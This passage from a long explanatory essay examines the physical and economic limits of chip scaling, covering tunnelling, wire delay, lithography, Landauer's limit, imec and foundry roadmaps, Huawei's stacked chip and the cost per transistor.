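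At a fixed voltage, doubling transistor density raises power per unit of area by a factor of 1.4, even if the clock runs no faster. Ten such doublings would raise it by a factor of 29. Designers can avoid the extra heat by leaving part of the chip idle at any moment, a practice known as dark silicon. The review *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) cites a forecast that 99 percent of a chip would soon have to stay dark. At a factor of 1.4 per generation, that would take about fourteen generations.

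### Electrons that pass through barriers

In quantum mechanics an electron can cross a barrier without having the energy to climb it, a process known as tunnelling. For a flat barrier of thickness d, the probability is roughly

**exp(−2d·√(2m(U − E)) / ħ)**

where U − E is the energy the electron lacks, m is its effective mass in the material, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. The thickness is in the exponent, so a barrier that works well at one thickness can fail at half of it.

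The gate insulator reached this point first. Dennard's rules require it to become thinner as the rest of the transistor shrinks, and by the time of Markov's review it was only a few atoms thick. Current leaked through it from the gate, and a missing atom could change how the transistor worked.

Manufacturers made tunnelling leakage through the gate insulator manageable by switching from silicon dioxide to hafnium dioxide. The gate's control depends on its capacitance, which is proportional to the insulator's dielectric constant divided by its thickness. Silicon dioxide has a constant of about 4, so a material with a constant of 20 can be five times as thick and still give the gate the same control. If the barrier is equally high, making it five times as thick raises the tunnelling probability to the fifth power, so one in a thousand becomes one in 10¹⁵. Materials with high dielectric constants,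 called "high-k" materials, tend to form lower barriers, which offsets part of this gain.

Tunnelling from source to drain is harder to prevent, because the channel itself is the barrier and the purpose of shrinking is to shorten it. Bharadwaj and colleagues expect this tunnelling to become serious below about 5 nanometres. Their example uses a barrier of 0.5 electronvolts and an effective mass of 0.19 times that of a free electron. With these values, the formula for a flat barrier gives a tunnelling probability of about 2 in 10¹⁴ for a 10-nanometre channel, 1 in 7 million at 5 nanometres, 1 in 13,000 at 3 nanometres and 1 in 24 at 1 nanometre. Each nanometre removed increases the probability about 24-fold. Heat carries electrons over a barrier of the same height with a probability of about 4 in a billion. The two leaks are equal at a channel length of about 6 nanometres, and in shorter channels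 raising the threshold voltage does little to stop the current.

In a short channel, the drain is also close enough for its electric field to lower the barrier, so the gate loses control even without tunnelling. This is why manufacturers have wrapped the gate around more and more sides of the channel.

Neighbouring gates on the most advanced chips are about 48 nanometres apart, much further than the names of process nodes suggest, because contacts and insulation also take up room. Ho and colleagues take a transistor to be roughly five times as wide as its gate is long, so gates of 5 nanometres would allow a spacing of 25. That is about half the present distance, so shrinking this dimension could double density once more. The industry roadmap they cite gives a more pessimistic forecast of 38 nanometres in 2037. Some published estimates of the shortest possible gate are as low as 3 nanometres,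 or even 0.5, about the size of silicon's repeating crystal unit. Bharadwaj and colleagues mention laboratory transistors with gates shorter than 1 nanometre, made with a sheet of molybdenum disulphide instead of a silicon channel, but making billions of identical devices is much harder than making one that works.

### When a transistor contains only a few of the atoms that matter

Manufacturers control how silicon conducts by adding small amounts of other elements, called dopants. The dopant atoms land at random, so their number varies from one transistor to the next. If a channel contains N dopant atoms on average, the typical variation is √N.

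As transistors shrink, the number of dopant atoms in each channel varies proportionally more. At an average density of one dopant atom per 1,000 cubic nanometres, a channel one micrometre long and wide and a tenth of a micrometre deep contains about 100,000, give or take 0.3 percent. A channel 20 nanometres long and wide and 10 deep contains four, give or take two. About 2 percent of these smaller channels would contain none, or around 1.5 billion in a chip with 80 billion transistors. All the transistors have to work at the same supply voltage, so designers must add a safety margin for the worst cases, which makes it even harder to lower the voltage.

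Moravec collected warnings from engineers in the mid-1970s who feared this problem. They were right about the mechanism but expected it to ruin chips at 3 micrometres, more than a hundred times the length in the second example. Markov notes that fin-shaped transistors have since reduced the problem, partly because a thin channel tightly controlled by the gate needs few dopants. Other irregularities remain, such as a rough edge or an insulator that is one atom thinner in places, because no choice of material can make atoms smaller.

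### Wires get worse as they shrink

Transistors improve in most ways when they shrink, but wires do not. A wire's resistance is proportional to its length divided by its cross-sectional area, so if its width and height both fall 1.4-fold, the resistance of each millimetre doubles. The capacitance per millimetre hardly changes, because the wire is thinner but also closer to its neighbours. Ho and colleagues find that capacitance stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre from 2007 to 2022.

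The time a signal takes along a wire grows with the wire's resistance times its capacitance. A wire that crosses the whole chip gets thinner with each generation but no shorter, so its delay doubles. A wire between neighbouring transistors also gets shorter, which keeps its delay the same while the transistors get faster. In very thin wires, electrons also scatter off the rough edges, which raises the resistance further.

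According to Markov, transistors accounted for most of the delay in a circuit until 2000, and wires have done so since. In 1995, an Intel researcher had already called wiring the real limit on fast chips. Designers responded by varying the wires, using thin, dense ones for short connections and thick, fast ones for long distances. Chips went from four layers of equally spaced wiring in 2000 to 16 layers whose spacings differed by a factor of up to 32. Designers also inserted repeaters, extra gates that refresh a signal on its way but calculate nothing. By Markov's account, repeaters made up 50 to 80 percent of all gates in high-performance chips in 2014, and their transistors count towards Moore's Law like any others.

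Replacing the silicon dioxide between the wires with a better insulator can cut the capacitance by at most a factor of about four, because silicon dioxide has a dielectric constant of about 4 and empty space has a constant of 1. Materials with constants close to 1 are often too brittle to survive manufacturing.

Distance limits computing speed, whatever materials are used. Nvidia's H100 graphics processor runs at 1.83 gigahertz, and light in a vacuum travels 16 centimetres in one of its clock cycles. Signals in real wires are far slower. Markov singles out a 1988 theorem by Fisher as one of the few limits that computers come near. If a calculation takes T steps on one processor, it takes at least about the cube root of T steps on a flat grid of processors, however many there are, because results have to travel. If T is a trillion, that is 10,000 steps. In a three-dimensional grid, the minimum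 is about the fourth root, or 1,000 steps. Kurzweil's three-dimensional sixth paradigm would therefore speed up such calculations, but by much less than in proportion to the number of processors added.

### How fine a pattern light can print

Manufacturers print the pattern of a chip by projecting light through or off a mask onto a light-sensitive coating, a process called lithography. The narrowest line they can print is

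**width = k₁ × wavelength / NA**

The numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The factor k₁ covers everything else, such as the illumination angle and the coating's chemistry.

The current machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. According to *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026), a guide to the plans of a Belgian chip research centre, they print lines 13 nanometres wide with a numerical aperture of 0.33 and 8 nanometres wide with an aperture of 0.55. Both figures imply a k₁ of about 0.32. At the same k₁, a proposed machine with an aperture of 0.75 would print lines just under 6 nanometres wide.

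A lens produces its finest pattern by combining two beams from opposite edges, which creates stripes that repeat every wavelength/(2 NA). Each line is half that wide, or 0.25 × wavelength/NA, so k₁ cannot fall below 0.25 for evenly spaced lines in one exposure. Extreme ultraviolet light has to travel in a vacuum, where the numerical aperture (NA) cannot exceed 1, so the narrowest such lines it can print in one exposure are about 3.4 nanometres wide.

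Chipmakers can print features smaller than the optical resolution limit of their machines. Markov's main example of engineers getting round a limit comes from the previous generation of lithography machines, which used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. With the best lenses, Ernst Abbe's nineteenth-century formula gives a resolution of about 69 nanometres, which seemed to rule out 65-nanometre features. Manufacturers nevertheless used the same light for the 45 to 14 nanometre nodes. They distorted the masks so that the blurred image came out right, lit them from chosen angles, and divided dense patterns between several exposures.

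The example is a little less impressive than it looks, because Abbe's formula gives the distance from one line to the next, and a line can be half as wide as that. "14 nanometre" is also the name of a node, not a measurement. Splitting a pattern between exposures still produces finer detail than a single exposure allows, though it adds work on each wafer.

### Which limits engineers can get round

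Markov advises looking for the assumptions behind a limit. The lithography limit depended on using a single exposure through a mask that looked like the pattern, and the gate insulator limit depended on using silicon dioxide. In both cases, engineers changed the method or material, while the underlying physics stayed the same.

The 60 mV rule stopped the voltage from falling about two decades ago and still holds, because it applies to any switch in which a gate raises and lowers a barrier and heat carries electrons over it. A different kind of switch could avoid this limit. Markov mentions one candidate, a transistor whose gate controls the rate of tunnelling. But such a switch would have to match the speed and reliability of conventional transistors, which the industry has refined for more than half a century.

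Forecasters have also been too optimistic. Markov recalls that the industry once predicted 10 gigahertz processors by the 45 nanometre node, but actual chips ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz. The forecasters had wrongly assumed that the power problem would be solved by then.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

All of these limits belong to particular devices. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found one in 1961 that depends only on temperature. Erasing one bit of information releases at least

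**E = kT·ln 2**

as heat, which at room temperature is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A bit has two possible states before erasure and one afterwards. Physical laws do not allow information to vanish, so it has to go somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules. Experimenters confirmed the principle in 2012.

Switching a gate in one of today's chips takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, according to Ho and colleagues. That is 35,000 to 35 million times Landauer's minimum.

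Much of that gap is needed for reliability. If the barrier between 0 and 1 is only kT·ln 2 high, the chance that heat carries an electron across is e^(−ln 2), or exactly one half, so the bit is random. A chip with 80 billion transistors, a tenth of which switch in each cycle at 1.83 gigahertz, makes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches per second. To limit errors to about one per second, the barrier has to be 44 kT high, or 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which is 64 times Landauer's minimum. Ho and colleagues similarly add one to two orders of magnitude for reliability.

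*Fundamental Limits to Moore's Law* (Kumar, 2015) calculates the smallest possible size of a switch that runs at the minimum energy. The uncertainty principle prevents an electron with so little energy from being confined to less than about 1.5 nanometres, which allows 47 trillion switches per square centimetre. If they all ran at full speed, each square centimetre would give off 3.7 million watts, about 600 times as much as the surface of the Sun. An H100 chip gives off about 86 watts per square centimetre. Cooling the chip would not reduce total energy use, because refrigeration needs at least as much extra energy as the colder switches save.

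Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information, an exception that matters more in the long run. An AND gate loses information because three different pairs of inputs produce an output of 0, while a NOT gate's input can always be recovered from its output. In 1973, Charles Bennett, also of IBM, showed that any computation can be done entirely in steps that lose no information, so no law of physics sets a minimum energy per calculation. This approach, called reversible computing, has remained a laboratory technique. Markov describes superconducting circuits that used less energy than Landauer's minimum, but they ran at four degrees above absolute zero and apparently could not be scaled up.

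### How much more efficient present chips can become

Ho and colleagues estimated the ceiling for ordinary CMOS by adding up the two largest energy costs of a floating-point operation, which are switching transistors and charging wires:

**energy per FLOP = Q·N + c·L·N·V²**

Q is the energy per switch and N the number of transistors that switch, with one wire for each. The wires have an average length L and a capacitance c per unit of length, and V is the supply voltage. No one knows how far each quantity can improve, so the calculation uses ranges:

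| Quantity | Range at the limit |
|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire per switch | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Capacitance of the wire | A tenth of today's value, up to today's value |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

They repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and calculated the efficiency for each draw. The central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. This is equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ sixteen-bit operations, because the circuitry needed to multiply numbers grows roughly with the square of their length. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² sixteen-bit operations per joule. **The estimate therefore leaves room for about a 200-fold improvement over the H100**, with a range of about 40-fold to 1,000-fold within one standard deviation.

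Energy efficiency in graphics processors has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 200-fold gain, or 7.7 doublings, would take 21 years. Counting from the H100's release in 2022 puts the ceiling at about 2043, with a range from 2037 to 2049. Chips released since the H100 will already have achieved part of that gain.

The estimate's main weakness is its wide ranges. The number of switches per operation alone spans a factor of 100, and the low end is for a bare multiplier with almost no control circuitry. An H100 uses about ten times as many transistors per operation as the simplest design would need. The estimate also covers only digital chips that separate memory from processor and lose their switching energy as heat. It excludes reversible logic, optical connections, carbon nanotubes and the memristors that a reader of Dettmers's essay proposed. It is an upper limit for one technology,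 and Kurzweil would say that it describes the end of the fifth paradigm.

At the ceiling, a chip using 20 watts, about as much as a brain, would perform 6 × 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations per second. That is more than Carlsmith's brain estimate of 10¹⁵ and about a third of Kurzweil's, so by those estimates silicon can surpass the brain's efficiency or come close to it. Dettmers's minimum of 10²¹ would take 3.4 million watts, compared with 700 million on H100s, so by that estimate silicon would remain at least 100,000 times less efficient than the brain.

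The efficiency limit is a much bigger problem for the 2045 prediction. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by then. Even at the limit, hardware that fast would draw about 340 gigawatts, the output of some 340 large nuclear reactors. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $34 million an hour, however cheap the chips were. His date therefore requires a technology outside the estimate's scope, as he always said it would, and that technology would have to use far less energy per calculation as well as be cheaper.

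Electricity limits price-performance long before that. Ho and colleagues calculate that the electricity to run an H100 for five years costs about $3,000, a tenth of the $30,000 the chip sold for in 2023. Even if the chip were free, the total cost would fall only elevenfold. After that, computing could become cheaper only through better energy efficiency or cheaper power.

### Limits for any possible computer

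*Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) calculates how fast a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could run, and how much it could store, if the laws of physics were the only constraint. A system with energy E can change from one distinguishable state to another at most 2E/(πħ) times per second. If all the computer's mass were available as energy, it would have 9 × 10¹⁶ joules (from E = mc²) and could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. The number of distinct states its matter can be in limits its memory to about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

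This computer would be a plasma at around a billion degrees. Correcting one error in every ten billion operations would require removing 4 × 10²⁶ watts of heat, slightly more than the Sun gives off. Lloyd also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter, storing one bit on each of its 10²⁵ atomic nuclei and performing 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second. Its total of 10⁴⁰ operations per second would be about 25 orders of magnitude beyond an H100. He estimated that Moore's Law would take 250 years to close the gap of forty orders of magnitude between the computers of his day and the ultimate one, and thought it highly unlikely to last that long.

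A few years later, Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, calculated a limit on how much information can ever be processed in the future of the universe. The universe's expansion is accelerating, so distant galaxies will eventually recede faster than light and pass out of reach. A civilisation could collect at most about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules from the matter it can still get to. The expansion also gives space a minimum temperature, below which nothing can cool without using energy. Dividing the available energy by kT·ln 2 at that temperature gives a maximum of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. They concluded that Moore's Law cannot continue for more than 600 years, which is enough time for 400 doublings of 18 months each, or an increase by a factor of about 10¹²⁰.

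Markov calls limits of this kind too loose to affect practical computers. They also lie far beyond every estimate of the brain's computing power.

### How much room is left

Expressing the limits in doublings makes them easier to compare. Each row is for a different quantity, so the numbers cannot be added together.

| Limit | From today's value to the limit | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between gates, if gates stop at 5 nanometres | 48 to 25 nanometres | About 1 |
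| Energy saved through lower supply voltage | 0.7 volts to between 0.5 and 0.2 | 1 to 4 |
| Lines per millimetre from one exposure to extreme ultraviolet light | 13 to 3.4 nanometres wide | About 2 |
| Efficiency of ordinary CMOS chips | 200-fold, counted from the H100 | 5 to 10 |
| Density of switches 1.5 nanometres across | 98 million to 470 billion per square millimetre | About 12 |
| Landauer's minimum energy per switch | 35,000-fold to 35-million-fold | 15 to 25 |
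| Lloyd's computer of ordinary matter | 10¹⁵ to 10⁴⁰ operations per second | About 80 |

Forecasts of when Moore's Law will end also differ because they concern different limits. In 2014 the industry consensus was that it would last another 10 to 20 years, on technical and economic grounds. A year later, Kumar expected chips to reach the limits he described in 30 to 40 years. Lloyd's forecast of 250 years and Krauss and Starkman's of 600 do not contradict either figure, because they apply to any computer, not just those built from silicon transistors.

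Transistor density has more room to improve than energy efficiency. If manufacturers packed switches as tightly as Kumar's limit allows, a chip would hold 4,800 times as many per unit of area as an H100, but the energy per operation could fall only about 200-fold in ordinary CMOS. Running all the switches at today's speed would then produce 23 times as much heat, about 2,000 watts per square centimetre, which is a third of what the Sun's surface emits over the same area. Long before transistors shrink to a few atoms, designers will have to run them more slowly, leave most of them idle, or find a switch that loses less energy.

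## How chip density still rises, and what it costs

Transistor density is still rising, but manufacturers now get most of the gain by rearranging the parts of a transistor, and increasingly by stacking them, rather than by shrinking every part. The gains are smaller and take longer to arrive than they used to, and it is unclear whether they still make transistors cheaper.

### From fins to stacked transistors

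Designers assemble logic from standard cells, ready-made blocks of a few transistors. Each cell performs one operation. All the cells in a set have the same height so that they fit together in rows, but more complicated operations need wider cells. A cell's width also depends on the gate pitch, the distance from one gate to the next. Engineers measure its height in tracks. A track is the space that one horizontal wire and the gap to the next wire take up, so a six-track cell is as high as six parallel wires with their gaps.

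Most cells contain both of the opposite kinds of CMOS transistor, called n-type and p-type. Traditionally the two lie side by side, and the cell also needs room for the wires that supply its power. Four changes save space:

- A fin-shaped channel carries more current than a flat one of the same width, so the transistor can be narrower. But fins can only be so tall, and a transistor that needs more current needs several of them next to each other.
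- Nanosheets replace the fin with a stack of horizontal sheets, each with the gate on all four sides. An extra sheet adds current without taking up more of the chip's surface.
- Backside power delivery puts the supply wires underneath the transistors. In older designs, power comes in from above through 15 or more layers of wiring and takes up room that signals could use.
- A CFET, or complementary field-effect transistor, is a pair with one type of transistor on top of the other, so the pair needs the floor space of one. According to *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation*, Intel's experiments with CFETs shrank logic circuits by 30 to 50 percent.

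Intel already makes chips with nanosheets and backside power, but CFETs exist only in laboratories. imec, a Belgian research centre that develops manufacturing methods with chipmakers, raised the share of working lower transistors on its test wafers from 45 to 85 percent, according to its September 2026 article *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies*. At that rate, a circuit of 100 such transistors would work less than once in ten million attempts. Fairchild had the same kind of problem with ordinary transistors in the 1960s. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, has shown a test circuit with about 1,000 stacked transistors, according to the 快科技 news report *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026). Nearly every transistor in such a circuit has to work, but a processor contains tens of millions of times as many.

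### One doubling in seven years

In May 2026, imec presented a fifteen-year roadmap for logic chips. The table combines the roadmap's dimensions with the dates in Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. The last column is gate pitch multiplied by cell height, which is the area of a cell one gate pitch wide.

| Node | Expected | Gate pitch | Cell height | Tracks | Logic density, N2 = 1 |
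|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 6 | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 5.5 | 1.22 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 5.5 | 1.54 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 4.5 | 1.89 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 4 | 2.36 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3 | 3.25 |

A 3.25-fold gain in density over twelve years is 1.7 doublings, or **one doubling about every seven years**. At Moore's pace of one doubling every two years, density would rise 64-fold in that time.

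Moore's 1975 method of separating growth into its causes can also be applied here. Of the 1.7 doublings, 1.0 comes from halving the number of tracks, 0.4 from narrowing the tracks from 22 to about 17 nanometres, and 0.3 from the gate pitch, which does not change between A10 and A5. More than half the gain therefore comes from better use of the cell, which resembles the "cleverness" that Moore thought was about to run out. This source of gains may run out as well, because halving the tracks again would leave one and a half, and it is hard to see how designers could wire up a gate with so few.

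After A3, imec plans to replace the silicon channel with sheets a few atoms thick, at a node called A2 around 2041. *Chips in the Flatland* (Trakarnvanich, Sanchali and colleagues, 2026), a review of these materials, proposes a test of their readiness. Transistors made from them, with gates shorter than 10 nanometres, would have to equal the best silicon ones on at least three of five measures, including current, electrical contact and consistency across 100 or more devices. No published experiment has passed, and the best results at that size come from single exceptional transistors.

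The dates are less certain than the dimensions. imec's September article confirms the order of the nodes and the three-track cells at A3 but gives no years. Xataka's *Los chips de 0,3 nm tienen fecha definitiva* also dates A3 to 2038, but says an imec slide from just over a year earlier put it in 2035. In November, 快科技 reported that imec's chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, now did not expect CFETs in commercial chips until 2036, at the 0.5 nanometre generation. The May roadmap had listed them as the leading candidate for A7 in 2033. If A3 slipped to 2040, one doubling would take more than eight years.

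The starting point is also idealised. Intel's current 18A process has a gate pitch of 50 nanometres and cells at least 160 nanometres high, so its cells are about a quarter larger than imec's N2 cell. TSMC's N3, however, already has a gate pitch of 45 nanometres.

### What the manufacturers promise

An industry-wide roadmap may be wrong about any one company, so the table lists the manufacturers' own targets as a check. The entries for N2 come from Lapedus's *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, those for A16 from VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026), and the rest from Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*. Each node offers either more speed at the same power or less power at the same speed.

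| Step | Mass production | Chip density | Speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, N3 to N2 | Late 2025 | More than 1.15× | +15% | −30% |
| TSMC, N2P to A16 | Late 2026 or 2027 | 1.08–1.10× | +8–10% | −15–20% |
| TSMC, N2 to A14 | 2028 | 1.2× | +10–15% | −25–30% |
| Intel, 18A to 14A | 2028 | 1.3× | +15–20% | −25–35% |

N2P is an improved version of N2, and A16 adds backside power to N2P. At its April 2026 symposium, TSMC still listed A16 for the last quarter of the year, but Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Tech Symposium 2026 By The Numbers* (2026) noted that TSMC's chart had moved it to 2027.

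TSMC promises 1.23 times the density for logic alone at A14, close to the 1.22 in imec's roadmap. The density of a whole chip rises only 1.2-fold in about three years, a rate that would double it every eleven years. Intel's 1.3-fold step would mean a doubling every eight years, if it arrives on time. TSMC plans to follow A14 a year later with A13, which is 3 percent smaller in each direction and saves 6 percent of the area. In Moore's day, the industry halved the area of a transistor with every generation.

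### The memory cell that stopped shrinking

TSMC's figure for a whole chip is lower than its figure for logic because a chip also contains memory and analog circuits. The company assumes a chip with 50 percent logic, 30 percent SRAM (static random-access memory) and 20 percent analog, according to *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* in Tom's Hardware. Caches are made of SRAM, which needs six transistors for each bit.

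Logic kept getting denser in the early 2020s, but SRAM hardly did. Bits&Chips' *Going from N5 to N3, SRAM barely scaled at TSMC* reports that logic became 1.6 to 1.7 times as dense, while the SRAM memory cell shrank by 5 percent in the first version of N3 and not at all in the next. With TSMC's mix of logic, SRAM and analog circuits, and no change in the analog part, making logic 1.65 times as dense makes the whole chip only about 1.25 times as dense. This affects AI processors most, since they need a lot of SRAM.

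Comptoir Hardware's *TSMC A14* (2026) gives the memory cell's size as about 0.021 square micrometres on N5, N3 and N2 alike. Intel's 18A has a cell of the same size, according to IEEE Spectrum (2025). N2 holds about a tenth more bits per square millimetre than N3, but TSMC achieved that by using less space for the circuits around the cells.

At A14 the memory cell should finally become smaller, by 19 percent, to less than 0.017 square micrometres. Hardwareluxx's *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund* reports a 28 percent rise in bits per square millimetre, after rises of 6 percent from N5 to N3E and 11 percent from N3E to N2. If logic density rises 1.23-fold and memory density 1.28-fold, the density of TSMC's mixed chip rises 1.19-fold, in line with the company's claim. It would rise only 1.10-fold if memory density stayed the same.

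Even with one good step, the three gains between N5, which went into production in 2020, and A14 in 2028 multiply to only 1.5. At that rate, SRAM density doubles about every 14 years. Chipmakers therefore also plan to move memory off the main chip. TSMC intends to offer SRAM stacked on A14 chips from 2029, and imec expects designers to put some SRAM in the slab of silicon beneath a processor.

### Huawei's second tier

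Layers of logic can also be stacked. The Chinese company Huawei has a particular reason to try this, because it cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines it would need to shrink transistors much further. In May 2026 it presented a "tau scaling law". Tau is the time a signal takes to travel along a chip's critical paths, and Huawei aims to shorten it with every generation by any available means. The tau law is a target Huawei has set for itself, unlike Moore's Law, which began as an observation about several years of chips.

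*Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (Tingbo He, 2026) describes the first phone processor made this way, a Huawei Kirin chip. Engineers divided its busiest circuits between two wafers, pressed the wafers together face to face and heated them until copper pads on both sides fused. The fused pads form 50 million vertical links, 1.5 micrometres apart. Transistor density rose from 155 to 238 million per square millimetre without finer lithography. Tingbo He calls this a 55 percent increase, though the two figures give 53.5 percent.

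Those square millimetres are the area that the stack covers, and each contains two square millimetres of silicon, one in each tier. If both tiers extend across the whole chip, each averages 119 million transistors per square millimetre, 23 percent fewer than the flat chip before it. **Density therefore rose by half measured by footprint but fell by almost a quarter measured by silicon.** Footprint is a sensible measure for a phone, where space is scarce, and it also reflects how far signals travel. It is misleading for cost, because a manufacturer has to process both wafers. If each wafer costs as much as the flat chip's, using twice the silicon for 1.54 times the transistors makes each transistor 30 percent more expensive, before the cost of bonding. Tingbo He calls the approach economically viable but gives no prices.

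Each added tier also increases density by a smaller percentage. A second tier can increase density by footprint by at most 100%, a third by 50%, and a fourth by 33%. To double density every two years by stacking alone, Huawei would need 32 tiers after ten years. CFETs could be a cheaper way to build upwards, because manufacturers form both transistors in a single sequence of steps in one version, the monolithic CFET.

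Tingbo He reports that the processor's AI block does the same work as its predecessor on 66 percent less power, although engineers had expected two active tiers to overheat. Folding a circuit saves some energy by shortening its wires, which take more energy to charge than transistors take to switch. Most of the saving, however, comes from lowering the voltage from 0.85 to 0.55 volts, which alone cuts the energy per switch by 58 percent. Huawei used the additional transistors for more cores, which can share the work while each runs slowly at low voltage. The voltage cannot go much lower. Ho and colleagues' cautious estimate of the practical minimum is 0.5 volts, which would cut the energy per switch by only another 17 percent.

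At full speed, the AI block does 141 percent more work than the old one and gives off more heat per square millimetre. A signal-processing block also gives off more heat per square millimetre than before, even at normal speed, because its area shrank by 40 percent but its power use fell by only 25 percent. Huawei made all these measurements itself.

### Does a transistor still get cheaper?

Greater density makes transistors cheaper only if density rises faster than the cost of a wafer. If A14 raises density 1.2-fold at the same yield, for example, the wafer has to cost less than 20 percent more. Smaller chips also slightly improve yield. 大原 (2026), in *TSMCも次世代「CFET」の全貌を披露！*, calculates the effect of the 6 percent shrink from A14 to A13 on a large chip of 20 by 30 millimetres, assuming one defect per ten square centimetres. The number of chips that fit on a wafer rises from 93 to 98, and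 the number that work rises from 53 to 57. The manufacturer could therefore charge 7 percent more for the wafer without raising the cost of a working chip.

For decades, processing a square centimetre of silicon cost about the same from one generation to the next, so a transistor half the size cost about half as much. A cost that halves every three years falls by 21 percent a year, and one that halves every two years falls by 29 percent. The economist Kenneth Flamm (2019), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, likewise puts the historical decline at 20 to 30 percent a year, and he found evidence that it had slowed markedly by the 2010s. Intel's managers disagreed at the time, saying that density was rising fast enough to make up for the increasing cost of each square millimetre. Flamm relied largely on public prices, which include profits, while Intel relied on internal costs that outsiders could not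 check.

Later evidence mostly supports Flamm. *AI Chips*, a 2020 report by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated that a wafer cost about $9,300 at TSMC's 7 nanometre node and $17,000 at 5 nanometres. TSMC's advertised logic density rose by the same factor, 1.8, so a logic transistor cost about as much as before, and one in a memory cell probably cost more. Density has since risen in smaller steps. In a report on an engineering conference, *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) write that improvements in scaling and chip cost "have slowed to a crawl". Tingbo He says that every chipmaker now pays more and gets less with each node, though Huawei has an interest in saying so. TSMC does not publish its wafer prices, so the size of the change in cost per transistor, and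 perhaps even its direction at some nodes, is disputable.

Equipment is one reason wafers have become so expensive. The newest extreme ultraviolet machines, which print 8-nanometre lines, sell for around $380 million each, about twice the price of the previous model. Chipmakers can instead use several exposures on older machines, and they disagree about which option is cheaper. Intel plans to use the new machines for at least some versions of its 14A node, while TSMC plans to make its A14 node without them.

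A factory requires hundreds of such purchases. In 2020 TSMC planned to spend $12 billion on its first factory in Arizona, which was to produce 20,000 wafers a month. Over five years at full output, that comes to $10,000 per wafer before wages, materials or electricity. According to Rock's law, named after Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel, the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, but actual costs have risen more slowly. Leading factories cost a little over $1 billion in the mid-1990s, so at that rate they would have cost nearly $200 billion by 2024. TSMC's budget that year was $65 billion for three factories, or about $22 billion each, which is closer to one doubling every seven years.

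Transistors can still be cheap when the factory is expensive, as long as it produces enough of them. But a company needs enormous sales to justify building such a factory, and according to Tom's Hardware only TSMC, Intel and Samsung can still make the most advanced chips. With so few companies left, the competition that Moore credited with speeding up the trend may be weaker.

### Eighteen times the research

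Research spending has grown too. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated the effective number of researchers behind Moore's Law by dividing semiconductor companies' total research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip grew steadily, by about 35 percent a year, while the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. By 2014, each researcher therefore contributed about one eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in the early 1970s.

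Some of that research served other purposes, such as saving power once Dennard scaling had failed, so the figure may exaggerate how much harder it became to increase density. Even so, it shows how a steady trend can require more work every year. Density kept doubling at a constant rate because research effort doubled about every ten years. If companies had kept their research at the 1971 level, density growth would have slowed long ago.

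The same numbers are more favorable to an intelligence explosion than they first appear. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled 4.2 times, a ratio of roughly five. This is the hardware counterpart of r, the ratio that must exceed 1 for the software loop to accelerate. If research effort keeps doubling every ten years but density doubles only every seven, as in imec's roadmap, the ratio drops to about 1.5. That is still above 1, but the calculation leaves out the years it takes to develop a new process and build a new factory, and it assumes that money and machinery grow as fast as research effort.

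### Dead and alive

In September 2022, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that Moore's Law was dead. He was defending the price of new graphics cards, arguing that wafers had become much more expensive and that buyers could no longer expect chips to get cheaper. Pat Gelsinger, who then ran Intel, said in the same month that the law was alive. He expected a package with a trillion transistors by 2030, ten times as many as in 2022.

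Both could be right, because Huang was talking about cost and Gelsinger about the number of transistors in a package, a set of chips mounted so closely together that they work as one. Tenfold growth in eight years is a doubling every 2.4 years, not far from Moore's pace. Past growth makes this plausible. Poulson, the 2012 server processor in Modis's data, had about 3 billion transistors. Apple's M3 Ultra, a 2025 processor that joins two chips, has more than 184 billion, according to Trakarnvanich and colleagues. The two are different kinds of product, but the increase from one to the other is a doubling every 2.2 years.

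Chip density is still rising, but more slowly than Moore's Law predicted. Tom's Hardware concludes from imec's roadmap that "Moore's Law is still here", since cells keep shrinking even if the gate pitch does not. Wccftech, writing about another imec roadmap, says the law continues at a slower pace, but calling one doubling in seven years Moore's Law stretches the term. Gelsinger, the law's best-known defender, conceded in 2023 that the doubling time had grown to nearly three years, so even he considered the law broken on a strict reading of the 1975 forecast of a two-year doubling.

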